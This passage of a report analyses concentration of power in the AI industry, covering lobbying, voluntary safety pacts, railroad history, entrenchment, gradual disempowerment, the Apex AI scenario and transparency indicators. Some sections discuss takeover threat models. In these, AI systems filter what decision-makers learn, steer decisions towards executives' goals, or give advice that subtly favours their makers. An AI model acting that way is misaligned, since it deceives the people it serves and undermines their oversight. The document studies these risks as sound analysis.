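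Politicians also had to fear the public backlash. By election day, two thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting a candidate for governor who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Members of Congress may reasonably decide that angry voters are more dangerous than a super PAC, at least while voters are paying attention.

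### Where the companies disagree and what they share

The New York primary shows that AI companies are politically divided. They disagree about how strict safety rules should be and whether Congress should override state laws. Executives and staff at the same company can also disagree, as they did at OpenAI over Brockman's donation.

Chip suppliers and some of their customers disagree about export controls. Nvidia and Anthropic both listed the issue in their 2026 lobbying filings. The year before, Anthropic had publicly called for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and Nvidia had objected. Their interests explain much of the disagreement, since Nvidia loses sales when the government closes a market, while an American developer gains if its Chinese competitors can't get chips.

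Rules on publishing model weights also divide the industry. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists these rules among the industry's main concerns. A developer can't recall weights it has published, so it would struggle to meet strict duties to prevent misuse. A developer that keeps its weights private could comply more easily and would face less competition from free models. Nvidia has reason to side with open-weight developers, because everyone who runs their models needs chips.

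All of these companies still gain from faster grid connections, more government purchases of AI, and public support for data centres. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about securing industrial policy that supports AI companies as about deterring regulation. Bloomberg describes both election networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". The networks disagree about safety rules, but neither is campaigning on the ownership of AI chips.

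Even disagreements among AI companies can protect the present distribution of power. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, approval by the House and the president's signature, so blocking a law takes much less support than passing one. If one group of companies can block a strict national law and another can block a weak one that overrides state laws, Congress passes neither, and companies that are already large keep growing under the old rules. The same obstacles also protect the public when the industry wants a law passed, as happened when it tried to stop state regulation.

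### Joint positions on safety

In September 2026, rival developers began to ask for similar things. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

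On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta made a voluntary agreement at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and external audits, Infobae reports. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

Supporters can make a good case that such steps protect the public. A common pace would let each developer spend an extra three months on testing without falling behind the others. Companies may also need to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but antitrust law makes them nervous about sharing information with competitors. OpenAI lobbied for protection from antitrust claims for sharing such information.

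Sceptics can point out that an agreement to spend less on AI development would be profitable for the companies even if AI were perfectly safe. In the contest model used earlier to explain rising fixed costs, three firms compete so hard on development that each spends all its revenue. If they all halved their spending, their market shares would stay the same and each would keep half its revenue as profit, but customers would get slower progress.

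Audits can also burden newcomers more than established companies. An audit that costs $20 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic but would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Myers West (2024), in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, argues that AI companies have taken advantage of the lack of coordinated regulation to create their own standard-setting forums, which then become central to how the industry is governed. On this view, companies that write voluntary standards define what counts as responsible before a legislature does.

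A voluntary pact would be fragile, whether it served as a safeguard or a cartel. In the contest model, a firm that returned to its old spending while the other two kept the agreement would win 59 percent of the business and increase its profit by half. Legal enforcement would make the pact more effective for either purpose, so the details of any enforceable version are very important.

Companies' behavior could show whether they are mainly concerned with safety or with protecting their position. If safety is their main concern, they would likely accept limits that reduce their sales. They would likely support rules that set the strictest requirements for the most powerful models and exempt small developers whose systems pose little risk. They would also be likely to let auditors publish bad results, and to share reports of dangerous incidents but not prices or launch dates. If incumbents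 are protecting themselves, the rules would more likely impose high fixed costs on every developer, and companies would more likely keep the money saved by slowing down as profit instead of spending it on testing.

The companies' response to binding law would be especially good evidence of their motives. The RAISE Act requires safety plans and incident reports, which resemble controls the companies accepted voluntarily. Yet Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, tried to end the career of the politician behind the act. The group objected to a patchwork of state laws. If that is the real objection, its donors should support a national law with similar duties and real penalties. They might still oppose one for a legitimate reason, such as a badly written definition, so their position on one bill wouldn't settle their motives. A company may also sincerely fear its technology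 and still prefer rules that hurt its competitors.

### The railroad comparison

In Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* (November 2026), Ethan Zuckerman uses the history of American railroads as a warning about AI. The United States spent 2.24 percent of GDP a year on building railroads between 1870 and 1890. He compares this with Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that spending on AI data centres will average 3.63 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032. Railroads needed so much capital that few people could own them, and their owners became rich enough to influence the governments that were supposed to restrain them. Industrialists of the period formed alliances called trusts, which charged monopoly prices, and they often bribed politicians to leave them alone.

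The government had helped create this power. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave land and credit to the builders of the first transcontinental line. In NPR's *How Trains 'Railroaded' The American Economy* (2011), the historian Richard White says the western lines would not have been built without public subsidies, because there was almost no business for them yet. He defines corruption as "the trading of public favors for private goods" and describes how Grenville Dodge, an engineer turned lobbyist, learned to create the appearance of public support outside Washington so that legislators would think voters wanted what the railroads wanted. Today, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, which planned a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI law, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

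Public anger eventually produced reform. Farmers and workers founded the People's Party to challenge railroads and banks. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened antitrust law in 1914, and the New Deal went further in the 1930s. By Zingales's count, restoring the balance took about four decades of reform. Some regulation may have helped the railroads. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that many railroad managers had welcomed federal regulation because it promised to end ruinous price wars, though other historians dispute this. Some people now have a similar suspicion that the AI companies' safety proposals would benefit the companies.

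The comparison has limits. A farmer in 1880 often had only one railroad within reach, while most businesses today can choose between several AI models. The largest AI companies have paid for most of their data centres themselves instead of relying on land grants. Lobbyists now have to file reports, so anyone can look up what Anthropic spent on lobbying last quarter. But railroads couldn't shape what their passengers read, whereas Zuckerman worries that AI companies could quietly tilt answers towards their political and commercial partners once people get most of their information from AI.

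Smith points out in *AI Data Centers Are Not the Railroads of Today* that railroad tracks stayed useful for decades, even after their first owners went bankrupt. A company that stops buying AI chips, however, will fall behind within a few years. AI companies therefore have to keep going back to investors for money and to local governments for power and land, and the investors and governments can ask for something in exchange each time.

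## When concentration becomes hard to reverse

The farmers and workers who suffered under the American railroads could still fight back with strikes and votes. An oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, becomes a catastrophe if it is entrenched, meaning that those who lose from the distribution of power can no longer change it. Stead and Hobbs make entrenchment one of their conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme.

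A market can be concentrated without being entrenched. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, yet the Dutch government can stop it from exporting them. But if ten thousand families owned all the world's robots in equal shares, and nobody else could make them share, their ownership would be entrenched even though the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be only 1 on a scale that goes up to 10,000.

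### What people can use against concentrated power

Workers have power because employers and governments need them. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that every ruler so far has depended on the willing cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Autonomous weapons and software could make much of that cooperation unnecessary, so a government could carry out orders that human soldiers would have refused.

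The same applies to large projects. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince all these people that the work is at least acceptable, but with an AI workforce they would have far fewer people to convince.

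Partial automation could give some workers more power. If AI did everything at a data centre except the electrical repairs, a strike by the electricians could shut it down. Nobody knows how long such gaps in automation will last. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that all occupations could be automated only by 2116.

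Governments that rely on taxes on wages have a reason to keep people healthy and employed, and they would have less reason if most of their revenue came from data centres. Taxes also let the public take back part of a large fortune, but its owners can resist. In November 2026, Californians rejected a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires after opponents spent $378 million, about three times what the two AI election networks spent on the midterms. In The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026), the economist Mariana Mazzucato writes that by the time governments try to tax a fortune, "the money has lawyers". But voters made the decision, and some may simply have thought it was a bad tax.

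Elections could continue after they stopped mattering much. In a scenario Hadshar described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Rapid change would also make elections less useful. An economy that grew by 20 percent a year would double within one presidential term, so voters might judge a decision only after it had become very hard to undo.

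Customers and governments have some power over an AI company as long as they can buy from another one. Cotra notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI systems made AI research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Cotra worries that the police and the army might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

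A lead would have to last a long time to make one company richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a company earns 1 percent of world output, which is more than any company earns today, and its income relative to everyone else's grows by 50 percent a year. It would reach half of world output after about 11 years and 99 percent after about 23. During that time, rivals could copy its technology and governments could intervene.

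Courts can order a company to change, but they need time, evidence and someone to enforce the order. The US government sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, declining to make it sell its Chrome browser. ChatGPT, which appeared after the suit was filed, had by then changed the market he was ruling on. Hadshar, quoted in Qureshi's summary of the podcast interview, doubts that checks and balances that evolved for human speed will work at AI speed. A company with thousands of AI lawyers could also file more motions than a court could read, unless the court had its own AI systems.

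To use any of these means, people have to know what is happening and who is responsible. Many may come to rely on AI systems to tell them. 80,000 Hours warns that such systems could give advice that subtly favours the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked how their training might skew them. Asking several companies' models would help only if the companies had different interests. If all the companies want more data centres, their models could all be biased towards building them.

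The news media may not be a strong alternative. *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* (Khoo, 2026) reports that only a third of American adults trust the mass media, and The Insider's *The rich get richer* adds that very rich people buy up media outlets. Low trust makes it harder for people to agree on what to change, though it doesn't always help the powerful, since people who distrust the news may also distrust corporate messages.

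Past regimes that shut most people out of power eventually fell to strikes, uprisings, foreign enemies or the death of a dictator. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove each of these threats. Strikes and uprisings would have little effect if machines did the work and the fighting, a government run by AI systems could preserve a leader's values after the leader died, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies.

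### When institutions no longer need people

People who lose one means of influence can usually fall back on another. An unemployed worker, for example, can still vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this fallback may fail because AI would weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

They give two reasons why these systems have served people fairly well. People control them directly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, skilled and reasonably cooperative even when nobody is holding the systems to account. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

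The process begins when AI can do a job more cheaply or better than a person. Employers who keep human staff then lose business to those who automate. As wages fall, people spend less, so their choices have less effect on what companies produce. The companies that gain can use their money to win over politicians and the public, which lets them automate more and earn more. The state gets a growing share of its revenue from AI profits, so it has less reason to represent its citizens. AI systems also produce more of the culture and even serve as companions, which may make it harder for people to organise.

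A failure in one system therefore makes it harder to repair the others. For example, a government could tax AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, but those companies would already be influencing the government and what voters thought of the tax. This can happen without anyone planning it and without AI systems that seek power.

Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of human influence that goes further than ownership by a few. They expect the pressure to reduce human involvement to reach decision-makers at every level, so even ministers and chief executives could eventually lose influence. Concentrated ownership might be a stage in this process, during which a small group still gains before it loses influence too.

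When the paper came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this failure seemed unlikely if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what they intended. He was more worried about people using AI to grab power. Kulveit replied that companies, states and other institutions deploy most AI systems, and that these institutions serve human interests less reliably than they appear to.

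The disagreement depends partly on whose instructions the AI systems follow. A shareholder with a loyal AI adviser could notice a company drifting from its owners' interests and vote to replace the board. A citizen with no shares and no job might get equally good advice but have no way to act on it. Reliable AI would therefore protect owners better than everyone else. This makes Greenblatt's objection stronger against the loss of all human control than against concentration.

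### The intelligence curse and oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes its name from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse government. A state that gets its money from oil doesn't depend on productive taxpayers, so its rulers have less reason to educate people or give them a say. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have similarly little reason to invest in people.

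Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. With a 30 percent tax on wages, and ignoring interest, the state gets back $15,000 and comes out $5,000 ahead. If AI cuts that gain in earnings to $20,000, the state gets back only $6,000 and loses $4,000. It might still pay for schools because parents vote or because education is worth having for its own sake, but it would no longer need them for revenue.

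Pensioners are hard to explain under this theory. They earn no wages and cannot strike, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. One reply is that pensioners have powerful allies in workers, most of whom have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. If nearly everyone lost their economic value at once, they would still have votes but no such allies.

Norway also shows that oil revenue doesn't have to corrupt a government. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Other democracies could treat income from AI in the same way. But most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still depended on them. This makes Norway weaker evidence that good institutions would survive full automation than that they can handle a windfall.

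Political scientists also disagree about the evidence from oil states. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found no sign that reliance on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over production from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profits.

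If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits once did. A government that wanted to fund itself from AI profits would have to tax those companies, and might end up listening to them more than to its citizens. A government that took over the companies would be more like the oil states of the 1980s.

### The Apex AI scenario and where intent comes in

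80,000 Hours uses an invented scenario about a company called Apex AI to describe how these means might be lost. It helps to ask whether each step requires anyone to seek power.

| When | What happens | Does anyone have to seek power? |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex's AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists, and rivals follow within months | No, ordinary competition is enough |
| Soon after | Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives | The government centralises on purpose, but for defence |
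| Soon after | Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security, data analysis and AI advisers | Not necessarily, because the leading company is an obvious supplier |
| By 2032 | AI replaces many workers, and AI companies generate most federal tax revenue | No |
| By 2032 | The president drops a plan to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, after the council's models warn of economic collapse | Only if someone skewed the models |
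| By 2035 | The two companies' AI systems draft most proposals, assess the options and filter what council members learn | Not at first |
| By 2035 | The executives' AI systems steer every major decision towards the executives' own vision | Yes |

Most of the steps could happen without anyone planning them, but the last one looks like a quiet power grab. Without that step, the AI systems might still favour Apex because of how Apex had trained them, and the council might still follow their advice. Power would then be about as concentrated, but nobody would have conspired to concentrate it, and the decisions wouldn't carry out anyone's vision.

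The scenario assumes extremely fast change. The US economy triples by 2035, which would require growth of about 20 percent a year from 2029, roughly twice China's rate in its fastest decades. Other countries stagnate, although they would have strong reasons to copy or buy the technology. Slower growth would leave more time at each step for an election or a lawsuit.

The merger is probably the best chance to stop the process. The president still has the legal power to oppose it but gives way because of a forecast from a council that runs on Apex's systems. A forecast from somebody without a stake in the merger might have changed the decision, but by 2035 it would be hard to find anyone who could produce one.

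### What the estimates measure

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for the research organisation Forethought, estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 40 percent chance of both would multiply the two numbers and get about a 9 percent chance that both happen and fewer than 25 people end up in control.

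Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percent. nonplus considers these less likely because the company's own government would probably notice the danger and could step in.

None of these figures measures concentration without a controller. If a few thousand large shareholders received nearly all the world's income and nobody else could change that, the concentration would be entrenched, but it wouldn't count towards the 23 percent because no group of fewer than 25 people would be in control. A dictator who used AI to take control of the world would count, even if hundreds of firms had shared the AI market until then. Even the 8 percent concerns company leaders who end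 up in control, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit for emergent concentration.

The estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise probabilities of AI catastrophe and recommends examining the path to each outcome instead. That is a good reason to focus more on the obstacle the post identifies, a government that can stop a company, than on the difference between 8 and 23 percent.

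A much larger group of experts has rated the centralisation of power as one risk among many. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, the experts rated risks anonymously and gave their reasons, and could then read one another's answers and change their ratings. This lets experts correct misunderstandings without having to defer to the most famous among them.

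The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that they adopted practical safeguards.

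Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered power centralisation one of the five most severe risks if nothing changed. It was also one of only five risks for which the experts saw a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but thought that developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

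The 10 percent figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of entrenchment, because a financial loss of $100 billion would also count. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's value when it listed its shares. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different paths in mind. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The study is better evidence that a broad group of specialists takes the centralisation of power seriously than that any particular version of it is likely.

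### Governments, rivals and break-ups

Governments can still stop AI companies, as the US government did when it halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model. It could also refuse permits for data centres or block chip exports, and no AI company has an army. These facts are strong evidence against an early takeover by a company. But the government's powers offer little protection if officials don't want to use them, perhaps because the companies supply most of the government's revenue or because a president is allied with one of them.

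A government strong enough to control every AI company could itself become the problem. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an interview in which Amodei worried that "one single government could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company". He would prefer oversight by several democratic governments together. As the head of Anthropic, he has an interest in not handing the company to any one government, but Forethought's estimates also attribute most of the risk to routes involving heads of government.

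Rivals can check each other even if there are only a few. Basu points out in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. He argues that restraint took hold after other countries acquired the bomb. The example is less clear-cut because the United States did not use the bomb again after 1945, though its monopoly lasted four more years, and its later rivalry with the Soviet Union nearly led to nuclear war in 1962.

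Competition between AI companies protects better against a power grab than against emergent concentration. It gives each company a reason to expose another's misconduct and to offer customers an alternative, but it helps much less where all of them gain from the same thing. For example, five developers might stop a sixth from taking over the government and still all welcome lower taxes on data centres.

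The United States has broken up dominant companies before, including one that the government itself depended on. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. In 1974 the government sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. The Defense Department had opposed the break-up because it relied on AT&T's network, but the Justice Department went ahead.

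These cases also show the limits of break-ups. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all the new companies, so ownership stayed as concentrated as before, and John D. Rockefeller became richer. Several of AT&T's former parts later merged again. Both cases also took years. Anthropic's spending on compute grew more than twentyfold in less time than the Standard Oil case took from the first filing to the Supreme Court's order.

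More importantly, the people who wanted these break-ups still had ways to fight. Journalists could investigate Standard Oil, voters cared about the trusts, and MCI could sue its competitor AT&T. The break-ups are good evidence that an oligopoly can be reversed, but they don't show what happens once its opponents lose these means.

AI might also not become powerful enough for this to matter. 80,000 Hours suggests that abilities such as persuasion could have a fairly low ceiling, or that AI-assisted research might speed up progress only a little, which would let slower companies catch up. The electorate, the media and most business owners would also resist losing the power they have today if they noticed in time, because they would be worse off if a handful of people made every important decision.

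### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people accept or even welcome concentration because they think it would make AI safer. A developer with no competitors would have no commercial reason to cut corners on testing. Fewer companies would also have models that could help someone build a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours considers this a serious argument, but it doubts that concentration would reduce the other risks overall, because the struggle for dominance could make everyone more reckless.

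Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, informally polled about a hundred people at a talk, around 40 percent of whom worked at frontier AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third. One month isn't much time to check a system that can do its own research. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests that people inside these companies don't expect them to be very cautious.

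Cotra thinks keeping several companies at the same level would stop any one of them from becoming too powerful, but the close race would leave less room for safety work. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would keep the leader from holding back its best system, though it could also put dangerous abilities on the market sooner.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, replied to the safety argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that AI could help people build weapons, but argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Fewer of the best researchers will be free to do this if they can study advanced AI only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He thinks the industry is drifting towards concentration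 "not by design" but because of the incentives of a few organisations and people.

Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company could quietly make its product worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. Researchers objected, and Anthropic changed course. Konwinski objects less to the choice itself than to Anthropic's assumption that the choice was its to make. The episode supports his point about outside criticism, but the policy protected Anthropic's business, so it offers little evidence about whether many developers are safer than one.

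Aviation doesn't entirely support his case either. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and flying is very safe, largely because independent investigators and regulators examine accidents. American regulators let Boeing do much of the safety checking on its 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. This suggests that correcting errors depends more on whether outsiders can inspect the product than on how many companies make it.

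The disagreement depends on whether having fewer developers reduces risk more than the loss of outside scrutiny increases it. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic model, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. A single developer would be safer if its risk stayed at 2 percent, but not if losing outside scrutiny raised that risk to 10 percent. Nobody has measured either effect. A single developer under real outside scrutiny might be safer than either arrangement, but it would also be the developer best able to refuse inspection.

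Konwinski also compares AI with the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made its foundations available to everyone. Khoo accepts that the early web was open but argues that a few companies later used this openness to close it. Both accounts can be true, since the basic protocols are still free to use and made it easier to start a company, but they did not stop a few companies from dominating search and social media.

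Ball thinks no company or oligopoly should control the economy, but he also thinks a world where any malicious person can easily harm thousands is badly balanced. Mistakes in either direction could be permanent, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights, and the public may not be able to restore competition after losing the means to demand it.

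## Monitoring, research and public information

Most of the warnings that regulators rely on come from unusual events, such as when companies notify a competition authority of a merger or a witness reports a crime. A developer signing a ten-year contract with its cloud company triggers no such warning, nor does an index fund buying another million shares. Officials who judge each decision separately can approve them all and end up with a market they would never have approved as a whole. To notice concentration that nobody controls, someone has to add up the decisions and compare the total with earlier totals.

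Detecting a rise in concentration takes years of consistent measurement, because the change in any one quarter is smaller than the likely error. Epoch's estimate of the five largest owners' share of AI compute rose by 8 points over seven quarters, or just over one point a quarter. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the difference between any two estimates has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. That would hide a one-point rise between neighbouring quarters, but the rise over all seven quarters is nearly three times as large as the error. A change of method can also look like a trend. Epoch's correction of April 2026 moved the share by about as much as nine months of growth, so anyone keeping such a series has to recalculate the old figures whenever the method changes.

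### Five indicators

The processes behind emergent concentration suggest a small set of things to track.

| Indicator | Main source | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ownership: the five largest owners' share of AI compute | Chipmakers' sales, outside estimates | Up to a year | Contracts that give someone else the use of the chips |
| Overlapping shareholdings: how much of each company belongs to investors who also own its competitors | Fund managers' quarterly filings | 45 days after the quarter | Private companies; who votes the shares |
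| Exclusive supply terms: how much of a developer's compute comes with exclusivity or a minimum purchase | Contracts filed with securities regulators | Days to years | Most private companies; prices the parties have blacked out |
| Dependence of public bodies: how much of an agency's work would stop if its main AI supplier withdrew | Government contract databases | 90 days for US defence contracts | Resellers, secret work, free or nearly free trials |
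| Political spending: lobbying and election money from AI companies and their owners | Lobbying and election filings | 20 days after the quarter for US federal lobbying | Donors to nonprofits; which bills the money was for |

Compute ownership is the slowest to measure. Hyperscalers publish their capital spending within weeks of each quarter, which gives an earlier but rougher signal.

Data on shareholdings arrive faster, but they can leave out large stakes in AI companies. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares has to report it. The rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, such as those Amazon holds in Anthropic. In future years, the public may have to rely on Amazon's own accounts to learn how much of Anthropic it owns.

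Spending is a poor measure of how much a public body depends on a supplier. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. An agency whose whole staff relied on one of them would have appeared in the contract data as a one-dollar customer. A better measure would be how long the agency would need to change suppliers and which work would stop in the meantime. An agency could find out by having one office use a different supplier for a week.

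Lobbying totals are too broad to show how much a company spends on lobbying about AI. Google's quarterly figure also covers tax, privacy and every other issue it lobbies on in Washington, so a rise may have nothing to do with AI.

Someone also has to decide in advance how to respond when an indicator changes. For example, a competition authority could promise a public inquiry if the five largest owners held more than 80 percent of compute. Without a fixed threshold, each small rise looks much like the last, so officials have the same reason to wait.

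### Three attempts to learn about Anthropic's compute

The public can learn about a company from what it volunteers, what outsiders work out, and what it must legally file. For Anthropic's compute, these sources gave very different results.

Voluntary disclosure provided almost no information about compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) awarded Anthropic none of the nine points available in this area, including one for naming the company that supplied its compute.

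Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a wide range for its outside estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity and describes two conflicting pieces of evidence. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at about three quarters of its own. Press reports put Anthropic's spending on cloud compute that year at only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The gap may exist because Anthropic grew mostly late in the year or because its chips were cheaper. Epoch relied mainly on the memo but allowed for a larger error because OpenAI was describing a competitor.

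For OpenAI, Epoch was able to compare two methods of estimating compute, one based on electrical power and one based on spending. They nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gives about a third more. It is unclear whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers, which could change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent. These estimates can show that a few developers use a great deal of compute, but they are not precise enough to rank two developers with similar amounts.

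Compulsory filing produced the most precise information. Anthropic had to tell investors the minimum it owed Amazon, $110 billion, and it can face lawsuits if that figure is wrong. But the public learned the figure about half a year after the deal, and only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares.

OpenAI had made no such filing by then, so outsiders had to look for it in other companies' reports. Nvidia said in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers, but did not give the company's name or the amount. Epoch concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

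Securities law produces this kind of information because it protects investors. An investor in Nvidia needs to know that much of its revenue depends on one developer, so Nvidia has to disclose that risk. Investors don't need to know whether the industry is becoming too powerful, and they may prefer a company that can raise its prices because it has no competitors.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

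The index in which Anthropic scored zero for compute is the best-known attempt to get AI companies to voluntarily disclose more. Wan and colleagues, most of them at American universities, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

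| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed that its model cost about $10 million. Wan and colleagues found that the largest developers, whose models are thought to have used the most compute, disclosed the least about it. Anyone tracking concentration would want that information.

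The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the criteria changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, while 55 were new and several of the revised ones were stricter. The index also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 46. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

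The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, and Wan and colleagues had to compile the reports for the other six companies themselves. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, so the index has no score for one of the largest owners of compute or for the largest AI chip company.

None of the 100 indicators covers shareholders, exclusive supply terms or lobbying. A few cover related information, such as the compute provider's name, the five largest government contracts and the main channels through which customers get the model. A future edition could add ownership and minimum purchases without changing its method.

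The scores are also a small example of companies acting alike. OpenAI and Anthropic matched on 85 of the 100 indicators. If their disclosures were unrelated, two companies with these total scores would match on about 51, though part of the difference is because some indicators are easy for everyone. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, as do Amazon, Google and Meta. All five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, which would produce similar scores without any contact between them.

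Monitoring of this kind is becoming cheaper. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information alongside the human team. On average, for each company, the agent found information on 13 indicators that people had missed, and missed information on 8 that people had found. Experts still had to check its answers, because it often returned material that only looked relevant. The agent ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies the team was grading. A permanent monitor could depend less on any one company by comparing answers from several developers' models.

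### What the law makes AI companies report

By the end of 2026, the European Union and California had disclosure laws in force for the largest AI models, and New York and Illinois had laws due to take effect at the beginning of 2027. All of these laws are mainly about safety.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used for training, and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little disclosure to the public. The Act addresses market reach only indirectly. The Commission can consider how many business users a model has when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties, but the Act's criteria do not include whether those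 businesses could switch to another supplier.

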